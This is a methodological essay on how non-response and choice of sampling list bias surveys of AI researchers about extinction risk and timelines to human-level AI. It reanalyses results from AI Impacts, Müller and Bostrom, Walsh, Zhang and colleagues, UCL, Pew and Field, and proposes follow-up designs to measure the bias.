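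In a stronger worst case, all of these people gave high risk estimates and none of them belonged in the sample. Removing them would lower the share of respondents who gave at least 10% on the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question from 47% to 41%. On the question about long-run outcomes, the share who gave an "extremely bad" result a probability of at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%. The 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome therefore doesn't depend on committed activists.

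Respondents who had thought little about the subject provide similar evidence. Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about it, and 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". People who had barely considered the topic seem unlikely to have answered the survey out of concern about it.

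Much milder concern could still have affected who replied. Of those who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 1,113, or about four in ten, had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject. Most of them were not specialists, but they were interested enough to have their own views, and perhaps to open an e-mail about "the future of AI progress". Even among people who had hardly thought about the subject, a vague unease might have made a reply a little more likely. The results for low-interest respondents are strong evidence that campaigners did not dominate the survey, but they provide little evidence about whether concerned researchers across the profession were slightly more likely to reply.

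### Twelve people who explained their refusal

In 2024 the team added a link for people to quickly say why they did not want to take part. Twelve of the nearly 18,000 non-respondents used it. AI Impacts reports that two of the twelve declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely campaigns to slow AI progress and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

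This is the only direct testimony from people who declined, and it suggests that the surveys missed some sceptics. But two out of twelve is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%, and people who explain a refusal may differ from those who don't. The reasons are also hard to interpret, because someone who says they have no time might have found the time if the subject had worried them.

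Grace thinks deliberate refusals of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she considers even that unlikely. If they did, and all of these people would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving at least 10% in the 2024 round would drop only from 51% to 46%, assuming the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did.

### How strong the selection would have to be

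Critics of the 2023 survey argued that its 15% response rate made the results nearly useless for judging what AI researchers in general think about risk. They said that many researchers seem unconcerned, and that these researchers would be less likely to open the survey and would answer it differently. The critics noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above about 60%. They also found the high figures hard to reconcile with conversations among computer scientists, including some sympathetic to worries about AI.

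Defenders of the survey asked how large the supposed bias was. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 20%. The defenders called that a significant correction, but no larger than other sources of error in the survey. They also doubted that selection was anywhere near that strong, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and gave people little reason to base their decision to respond on their views about risk.

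The defenders also argued that if an attitude so loosely connected with the invitation could double the chance of a reply, many other attitudes should have equally large effects, which cannot all happen at once. Measured response rates differed between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, by a ratio of about 1.5 to one, and the defenders considered a similar ratio plausible for selection by opinion. That ratio would put the true share of concerned researchers near 30% if they were more likely to respond than others, and near 50% if they were less likely.

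The defenders were right to insist on a number, but 1.5 is an educated guess. Response rates could differ more by opinion than by demographic group. The largest demographic ratio is also slightly above 1.5, since industry researchers responded at 61% of the overall rate, which means everyone else was more than 1.6 times as likely to respond as they were. The critics' impressions from conversation also have a selection problem, because people mostly talk to colleagues they know.

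The same method works for the 2024 round. Portfolio gives the share of respondents who put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more as 51%, across all versions of the question. Call these people "concerned", let $p$ be their true share of everyone invited, and suppose they were $k$ times as likely to respond as the others. The odds of finding a concerned person among the respondents are then $k$ times the true odds, so dividing the observed odds by $k$ recovers the true ones:

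$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{0.51}{0.49}.$$

The observed odds are 1.04. With $k = 2$ the true odds are 0.52, and $p = 0.52/1.52$, or 34%. The calculation needs only the average response rate of each group, so variation in willingness to respond within a group doesn't affect the result. The last two columns below assume an overall response rate of 10%.

| Concerned people's likelihood of responding, compared with others | True share giving at least 10% | Response rate of concerned people | Response rate of others |
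|---|---|---|---|
| Three times | 26% | 20% | 7% |
| Twice | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| 1.5 times | 41% | 12% | 8% |
| Equal | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| Two thirds | 61% | 8% | 13% |
| Half | 68% | 8% | 15% |

A small difference in response rates could change the median of 10%, because only 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%. If concerned people, meaning those who would give at least 10%, were just 5% more likely to respond than others, fewer than half of those invited would have given at least 10%, and the median would fall to a lower answer, perhaps 5%. Across all versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% was about 47% in 2023. If the response rate of concerned people relative to others had grown by a factor of 1.2 between the rounds, that would account for the whole increase without anyone changing their mind.

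The 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome in 2023 is less sensitive to response bias, but it could still be too high. The true median would be below 5% if researchers who would give at least 5%, who made up 58% of respondents, were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, a ratio within the range the defenders thought plausible. But the bias would have to include people who gave only 5%, not just the very worried.

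By contrast, a large minority of the invited researchers would still be concerned even if selection were strong. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, about a quarter of those invited would have given at least 10%. For the share to fall to one in ten, concerned researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to respond, with about half of them replying and only 5% of everyone else. The invitation was too vague to make such a large difference believable.

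The share of researchers with very high estimates is more sensitive to response bias. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. If researchers with such estimates were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share was 15%, or about 10% if they were three times as likely. Correcting for this would lower the published mean in particular.

### Designs that would measure the bias

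The easiest check is to compare early and late respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts sent most invitations on 15 October and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd. If concerned researchers are more eager to answer, high estimates of risk should be more common in the first wave of responses than in the last. A steady decline from wave to wave would suggest that people who never answered might be even less concerned. A flat pattern would be only weak evidence against this bias, since nonrespondents could still differ from respondents.

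Randomised payments would be more informative. In a small trial in 2023, Grace and colleagues invited a random 5% of the list with an offer of $50 and another random 5% with no offer. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. To learn about bias, researchers would also have to compare the two groups' risk estimates. If money mainly attracts people with little interest in the subject, lower estimates in the paid group would suggest that an unpaid survey over-represents worried researchers.

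With about 1,000 invitations in each group, the 2023 trial could detect only a large difference in opinion. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. But more money may not bring many more replies from well-paid researchers. Grace has said that she tried $100 in 2022 and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. Critics doubted that the fall was more than chance. They proposed offering $100 each to a random sample of about 4,000 people instead of inviting everyone. This would cost about $120,000 if 30% replied. A smaller sample would make the results somewhat less precise, but the survey is more precise than it needs to be.

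An intensive follow-up of non-respondents would be most likely to settle the dispute. The team could choose 300 of them at random and ask only one or two questions. It could offer several hundred dollars, telephone people, or have a respected colleague make the request. The team would need to pursue everyone in the sample, because otherwise it would only hear from the next most willing people.

Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the 2024 survey barely narrows down the share of all invited researchers who are concerned. At a 10% response rate, the 51% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or higher make up about 5% of everyone invited. The true share is about 5% if all the non-respondents would have given a lower figure, and about 95% if none of them would have.

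Suppose that 210 of the 300 people in the follow-up answer, and 84 of them give at least 10%. The concerned share of all non-respondents would then be between 28% and 58%, depending on how the remaining 90 would have answered. With the original respondents included, the concerned share of everyone invited would be between 30% and 57%, with a sampling error of about five points at either end. At $300 a reply, payments would total $63,000, less than AI Impacts spent on respondents in 2023. If only half of the 300 answered, with the same division of opinion, the range for everyone invited would widen to between 23% and 68%.

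## Early surveys that put the same questions to different groups

Asking the same questions of several groups, each recruited differently, is a cheaper way to learn about recruitment than following up non-respondents. If the groups disagree, the wording can't be the reason. Three teams did this between 2012 and 2018, and the design is still in use. In 2026, for example, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about the arrival of general AI for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

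The three surveys' forecasts are out of date, because the dates that researchers give in AI Impacts surveys have since moved by more than a decade. But the gaps between groups that answered at about the same time are still good evidence of how much the choice of sampling frame can matter.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed about 550 people for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts later used an almost identical outcome question.

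Two of the four groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Participants in a 2011 Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists, and often critical of claims that progress would be easy. Those at two Oxford conferences in December 2012 were mostly technical researchers committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. For the other two groups, Müller and Bostrom wrote to the mailing list of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and to the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

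| Group | Invited | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy-of-AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
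| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

People who had attended the conferences knew who was writing to them, and they replied far more often than the other two groups, most of whose members probably did not know. The invitation revealed more than AI Impacts' later e-mails did, because it named both researchers and said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, whose subtitle includes the word "dangers".

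On average, AGI delegates thought an existential catastrophe three times as probable as the most cited authors did. People who expect human-level AI soon may also fear it more, but that would not explain the philosophers' answers. Their median date for human-level AI was close to that of the two technical groups, yet they put the chance of catastrophe at 18%.

### How the keenest groups came to dominate the total

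The survey's headline figures pool all 170 replies with equal weight, so a group's influence depends on how many of its members Müller and Bostrom invited and what share of them replied. AGI delegates were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, while members of the Greek association were 46% of the people invited but 15% of those who replied.

The pooled median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, although the medians of the other three groups fall between 2048 and 2050. This is probably because many respondents chose the round year 2040. The pooled median was also higher than the other groups' medians on a question about how likely machines would be to greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching human level. The median was 90% among AGI delegates, between 50% and 60% in the other groups, and 75% overall.

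Recalculating a median requires the individual answers. The risk figures are means, so the published group results are enough to reweight them:

| Weighting | "Extremely bad" | "On balance bad" or "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply counts equally | 17% | 31% |
| Every group counts equally | 14% | 28% |
| Every invited person counts equally | 12% | 25% |
| Only the 100 most cited authors count | 8% | 21% |

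(The first figure should match the published 18%. Some respondents may have skipped the question, which would explain the small discrepancy.)

The gap between 17% and 12% illustrates the covariance formula for non-response bias. The groups most willing to reply were also more worried, which alone raised the mean by five percentage points. The calculation doesn't measure selection within each group, since it assumes that the 26 Greek respondents represent all 250 members.

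None of the weightings is correct. Equal weights give a national association and the attendees of two Oxford conferences the same importance in the AI field, for no particular reason. Weighting by invitations gives the Greek group almost half the influence. The four groups together don't form a population that a reader would want to know about, so their results are better quoted separately.

Commentators have differed over which figure to cite. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser cited only the 8% from the most cited authors, although he then led MIRI and might have been expected to prefer the pooled 18%. The pooled figure was misreported when it reached a wider public. Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* (2015) quotes a newspaper summary in which 18% of "170 of the leading experts"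 believe that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe. The 18% was an average probability, not a share of people. The summary also describes everyone in the survey as a leading expert, although only 29 of the replies came from the list of most cited authors.

Removing the conference groups lowers the estimate, but Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell point out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the overall effect would be bad or extremely bad. The 6% and 8% from the two technical groups are close to the 9% mean in the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, though the mean in the 2022 round was 14%.

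### Conference venues in 2018

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020), in *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, compared mainstream AI researchers with people specifically interested in human-level AI. In the summer of 2018 they approached attendees in person at two mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at the Human-level AI Conference. The completion rate was 37.5% at the mainstream conferences and 50.6% at the specialist one, a ratio of about 1.3. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, AGI delegates were six times as likely to reply as members of the Greek association. Pooling the 2018 answers therefore gives the more interested group much less extra weight than pooling Müller and Bostrom's does.

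Across all venues, the median forecast was a 50% chance that AI systems could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. Attendees of the Human-level AI Conference gave a median of 15 years for the 90% milestone and were more certain of their dates. The median at the mainstream venues must therefore have been at least 25 years.

For the next decade, however, respondents from different venues gave nearly the same forecasts. The median estimate was that existing AI could automate 22% of the tasks people are paid to do, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Perhaps everyone could base short-range forecasts on the same recent systems, while long-range forecasts depended more on the outlook that had brought people to a particular conference. If so, recruitment should affect answers about extinction more than most, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about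 automation.

Respondents at the specialist venue still tended to forecast earlier dates after the statistical model adjusted for occupation, region and gender. Venue and these characteristics together explained at most about 16% of the variation in the forecasts. Forecasts differed far more among people at the same conference than between conferences.

### AI researchers, roboticists and readers of a news site

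Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that the AGI delegates had pulled Müller and Bostrom's dates forward. In early 2017 he repeated their question about human-level AI with 200 authors from two mainstream AI conferences and 101 robotics specialists. He also invited readers of The Conversation, a website on which academics write for the public, and 548 responded. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, gives these medians:

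| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics specialists | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two expert groups gave nearly identical forecasts, but the lay readers expected human-level AI more than twenty years sooner. Walsh notes that Müller and Bostrom's pooled median of 2040 is closer to his lay readers' median than to his experts'.

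Even if he is right about the AGI delegates, they account for only part of the 21-year gap between 2040 and 2061. The 100 most cited authors had given 2050, 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI authors. Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer format. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000 and left answers of "never" out of the averages. Walsh offered eight options, including "never", with nothing between 2050 and 2075, and estimated the medians by interpolation.

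Walsh doesn't report response rates. He sent questionnaires to the roboticists until at least 100 had replied, so that group favours people who answer quickly. The lay readers chose to take part by following a link in an article that described a well-known study of jobs at risk from automation and a computer program's victory over top poker players. Walsh's comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of being a layperson from the effect of having just read the article.

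Other evidence about the public is mixed. In a 2017 pilot described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans recruited through a website for paid online tasks gave a median probability of 62% that AI would match the average person's intelligence by 2037. These respondents were optimistic even though they had not come through the poker article. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* covers people who had made public predictions since 2000. The median predicted year was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. People in this last group had chosen to make a public prediction, some perhaps because they thought the experts were too excited. Non-experts can thus expect human-level AI decades earlier or decades later than AI researchers do, depending on how the non-experts are selected.

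Surveys are even harder to compare when both the question and the group change. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. According to Walsh, two thirds expected superintelligence in more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts do not see a threat. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had asked only about timing, and that his results were consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey.

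### Whether recruitment caused the differences

Chance is one alternative explanation, because Müller and Bostrom's groups were small. If individual answers about an "extremely bad" outcome had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 16-point gap between AGI delegates and the most cited authors would be about 2.9 times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The 10-point gap between the philosophers and the most cited authors would be only 1.7 times its standard error, and the gap between the philosophers and AGI delegates could easily be noise.

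The ten-year differences in dates are even weaker evidence. In 2011 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg asked a similar question at another conference on machine intelligence, and the 35 people who answered gave a median of 2050. That group overlapped substantially with the AGI community, yet its median was the same as the one the most cited authors gave two years later.

Non-response within the groups could also have created some of the differences, but probably not the largest one, between the AGI delegates and the 100 most cited authors. If all 39 AGI delegates who did not reply had put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at zero, the mean for all 111 would still have been about 16%. The 100 most cited authors would have matched that mean only if the 71 who did not reply had averaged 19%, more than twice the average of the 29 who did.

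Müller and Bostrom worried about the opposite bias, that people who think human-level AI is unlikely or a confused idea would decline to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophers and the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal e-mail. Three replied, and the dates they gave showed no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did. But three answers are far too few to tell, and the check did not cover the risk question.

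The groups also differed in more than how their members were invited. The most cited authors were older than the average academic and often American, while the Greek association was a national body. The groups also disagreed about AI itself. When asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of AGI delegates included emulating a whole human brain, while none of the most cited authors did. These comparisons therefore can't establish why AGI delegates were more worried, or whether they became worried before or after they took an interest in the subject.

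The cause of a difference between groups matters less to someone choosing a sampling frame, because changing the list also changes the respondents' ages, nationalities and convictions. In these surveys, switching between mainstream technical lists made little difference. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors were two percentage points apart on catastrophe, and Walsh's AI experts and robotics experts were four years apart on timing. Answers shifted more when surveys recruited at meetings on general AI or the philosophy of AI, or among readers of a news article.

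## Researcher surveys that used other lists

Few surveys of AI researchers recruit at meetings on general AI, so the early comparisons don't show how much answers differ between ordinary lists of researchers. Four later surveys used lists ranging from two familiar conferences to the researchers who wrote more than 43,000 preprints. These surveys also asked about different risks, which makes their results harder to compare, regardless of sample size.

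### The same two conferences, a different team

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) came closest to repeating an AI Impacts survey independently. The survey went out in September 2019 to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 (20%) responded.

Participants divided probability among the same five long-run outcomes for humanity that earlier surveys had used. The median was 20% for an "extremely good" outcome, 27% for "on balance good" and 2% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, which had similar response rates.

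A change in the question might explain this gap, but the list of conferences can't. AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues asked most participants about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The second kind of machine is less capable, and respondents may have found it less dangerous. The gap is also small, since a modest shift in opinion can move a median from one popular round number to the next.

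Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that respondents more often worked in academia and had lower h-indexes. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias". AI Impacts later also found that industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to reply. Since both teams missed the same kinds of people, the cause is probably something that busy or well-paid researchers dislike about e-mailed surveys, rather than the reputation of AI Impacts.

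### Discarding answers after collection

Only 296 of the 524 responses were used in the main forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Zhang and colleagues removed 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities did not rise over time even though they were cumulative, and two who had typed unintelligible text instead of numbers. The forecasts therefore came from 11% of the authors contacted.

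Discarding answers is a second selection step. To influence the published result, a person must first reply and then give answers that the team keeps. If person $k$ replies with probability $a_k$, and the team keeps a reply from this person with probability $b_k$, the response propensity in the formula for non-response bias becomes

$$\rho_k = a_k\, b_k.$$

A survey with representative respondents can still produce biased forecasts if certain kinds of respondents skip the forecasting questions. For example, people who think "human-level AI" is a confused idea might answer only the other questions.

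Suppose that half of the 296 people expected human-level AI before 2060. Including the 214 people who skipped the forecasts could lower that share to 29%, if all of them would have named a later date or said "never", or raise it to 71%, if all of them would have named an earlier date. Including the 14 people removed for incoherent or unreadable answers could move the share by only a point or two.

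The true effect was probably much smaller than these limits. A technical error left out some questions for part of the sample, and the team e-mailed a corrected version five months later. Some of the 214 may have missed the second e-mail, which would have little to do with their views on AI.

The 2% median for an "extremely bad" outcome comes from a different set of people, the 373 participants who answered that question. They include some of the 352 respondents from 2016 whom the team contacted again. "296 researchers" is therefore the wrong number to cite with the 2% median, and a survey's overall sample size does not show who answered its question about risk.

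Of the 352 people from 2016, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Those 49 people's forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who did not. Such researchers tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate could make both dates too late as estimates for all 352. It could not by itself produce the 14-year shift, because the same 49 people gave both answers.

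### Authors of preprints

The survey that Grace compared unfavourably with her own, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), used a much broader list. The team, from University College London (UCL), started from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They chose it partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 different authors.

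In June 2024 the team e-mailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and later sent two reminders. It offered no payment. People started 7,595 questionnaires and completed 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260.

This list includes people who develop AI, scientists from other fields who apply it, and social scientists who study it. But it did little to fix the shortage of industry researchers. Universities and research organisations employed 77% of the respondents, and companies and the public sector employed the other 23%. The questionnaire was available only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

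AI Impacts criticised the survey in October 2025, before the UCL team's 2026 paper described the method in detail. It objected that the response rate was 4% and that the team had not made clear how it selected the population, had apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires, and had reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

The 4% is correct if it means analysed questionnaires as a share of invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. This is the fairer figure to compare with AI Impacts' 15%, which counts everyone who answered at least one question. The rates for finished questionnaires were about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts had about twice the response rate or more on either measure, though it paid its respondents.

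The UCL team has now published the categories and dates it used, so anyone could rebuild a close approximation of its list. O'Donovan and colleagues chose the website and categories for convenience but drew names from the resulting list at random, so their sampling was stricter than their term for it, "purposive, convenience sampling", suggests.

AI Impacts was right about the exclusions. The team left out 1,058 completed questionnaires, or 20%, because the respondents had not clicked "yes" on a consent form. This ethical rule has no obvious connection to opinions about AI. Even if the excluded people had been twice as likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry, including them would have raised the overall share only from 3.4% to 4.1%.

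Drop-out is a more serious concern. About 30% of people who started the UCL questionnaire did not finish it, compared with 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The remaining criticism, about non-response bias, is also largely fair. The team made some effort to reduce this bias by sending reminders, but reports no comparison of respondents with non-respondents. It accepts that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly. A survey from a department that studies science and society might appeal most to researchers who already worry about AI's present social effects, just as one from AI Impacts might appeal to those who worry about extinction.

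### What the preprint authors worry about

The UCL team asked about risk in two main ways. It first offered a list of possible negative effects on people's lives, taken from a British government survey of the public, and let respondents select several. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% chose misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% reduced social interaction. The British public chose the same top three.

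The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, up to three per answer. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. The team presents this result as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term dangers in AI safety research.

These rankings depend on how finely the team divided the answers. Nearly a quarter of answers fall into at least one of the four categories for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Answers related to losing control of AI are also split, among existential risk, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These five shares add up to 12%, although the combined share would be lower if some answers belong to more than one category.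 Merging the five could have put loss of control near the top of the list, but merging the four kinds of use as well would have created a category about twice as large.

The 3% also leaves out any researcher who is concerned about extinction but worries more about something else, because the question allowed only one greatest worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still write "misinformation", because misinformation is already happening. This makes the 3% easy to misread as the share of researchers who are concerned about extinction. A member of the team, Karanam, answers "Our survey suggests not" in the headline of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The 3% is compatible with the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10%, because those are probabilities and the 3% is a share of people.

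O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts question, arguing that asking for a probability treats researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. This is a reasonable argument for asking other questions too, but it is less persuasive as a description of what the AI Impacts surveys found, since their published answers range from 0% to well over 50%. The UCL question also doesn't show how worried people are about anything except their greatest worry.

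Respondents' answers were strongly related to their beliefs about future AI. About 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was named by 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. A survey that recruited from a list with more people who expect AGI would therefore find more worry about extinction, even with identical questions. But changing the proportions of the two groups could not make existential risk the most common answer, because only 5% of the more worried group named it.

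### Conference speakers in the United States

The Pew Research Center recruited from the widest range of professions. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of authors and presenters from 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. These included technical meetings such as NeurIPS and AAAI, the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, and trade events on AI in business, finance, health care and government. Where a conference published no proceedings, the team used its list of speakers.

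The team identified 8,377 people who appeared to live in the United States, found e-mail addresses for 7,933 of them, and received 1,013 completed questionnaires. It reports a response rate of 12%, with the people it could not contact included in the denominator. This method is stricter than those behind the 15% and 7.6% above. Another 29 people were ineligible because they did not confirm that they lived in the country and worked on AI.

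The first 600 invitations, sent in August 2024, brought very few replies. The team waited until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation to stress the importance of the topic, and tested a $25 gift card on 400 people before offering it to everyone. AI Impacts, by contrast, keeps the topic vague in its invitation. Stressing the topic's importance may raise the response rate, but it gives people with strong views about AI, on either side, an extra reason to reply.

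Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at a college or university, and 40% were students. Women made up 21%, about twice their share in the conference surveys by AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues, partly because Pew had included NeurIPS groups such as Women in ML to reach under-represented researchers. This affected the results a little, because 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The overall share was 56%, and would have been about 60% if women had made up only 10% of the sample.

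McClain and colleagues describe Pew's expert results as representative only of the people who responded. They could not weight the answers because there is no authoritative count of AI experts by age, sex or employer. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, an interview about the method, senior researcher Brian Kennedy answers "No" when asked whether the results represent all AI experts. The report's margin of error, 3.1 percentage points, covers only chance variation.

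Pew Research Center asked experts about seven possible concerns but did not ask about extinction. Its *Topline* (2025) gives the full wording and answers. The share of experts who were extremely or very concerned was 70% for people getting inaccurate information from AI, 65% for impersonation, 59% for misuse of personal information, 55% for biased decisions and 25% for job losses. The other two concerns were people not understanding what AI can do and less connection between people.

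The closest question to one about extinction was how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 20% answered "extremely likely" or "very likely", 30% "somewhat likely", and 46% "not too likely" or "not at all likely". The public was more worried, with 35% choosing one of the top two answers.

"Major harm" covers much more than extinction, and a respondent might have had fatal accidents, autonomous weapons or mass unemployment in mind. The 20% therefore doesn't show how many experts expect a catastrophe for the whole species. The 46% also doesn't show how many dismiss extinction risk, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance would probably call it "not too likely", and someone who expects the danger to arise after 20 years would have no reason to mention it here. The same people could have given a median of 5% on the AI Impacts question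 without contradicting themselves.

### Safety researchers from one fellowship

The smallest of the four surveys, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), recruited people in several ways. Field e-mailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, but he also included about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, to which he belonged. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

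Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Safety researchers stood apart on the second statement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
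| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field also asked how well participants knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of the term or knew it only by name, and among academics the figure was 70%. Participants least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts.

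This advice assumes that learning the concepts makes people more concerned, but recruitment could also explain why familiarity and concern are correlated. People apply to a safety fellowship because they are already worried about AI, and they learn the terms there. Adding a few of these very worried and very familiar people to a sample of ordinary machine-learning researchers creates a correlation across the whole sample, even if familiarity doesn't affect anyone else's views.

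Very few of the respondents were safety researchers. The published percentages for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, so about 25 of the 111 respondents probably did not state a profession. Every average for the safety group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of its members rated the statements.

Seven people can still noticeably affect a correlation. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they scored about 1.8 points lower than the academics and industry researchers combined. If they also scored two points higher on a five-point familiarity scale, the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.2 points, and familiarity and opinion were unrelated within each group, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2. Field's diagram of related beliefs includes correlations from 0.25 upwards, so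 the mixture of groups could account for much of a correlation at the low end of that range, though probably not all of a strong one.

Non-response could have had the opposite effect, weakening the link between familiarity with AI safety and concern about it. If researchers replied only when they were familiar with AI safety or worried about it, the sample would be missing people who were neither, and including them would have strengthened the link. The simplest check is to recalculate the correlations for the NeurIPS authors alone. If the correlations remained about as strong, the fellowship could not explain them, although it would still be unclear whether familiarity leads to concern or concern leads people to read about the subject.

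The fellowship has less effect on the overall level of concern. Without the seven safety researchers, average agreement that technical researchers should be concerned would fall only from 3.92 to about 3.85.

### The list and the question changed together

| Survey | List | Invited | Analysed | Risk question and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2,652 | 296 for the main forecasts (11%) | Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome: median 2% |
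| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of preprints in four categories | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) | Greatest worry: 3% named existential risk |
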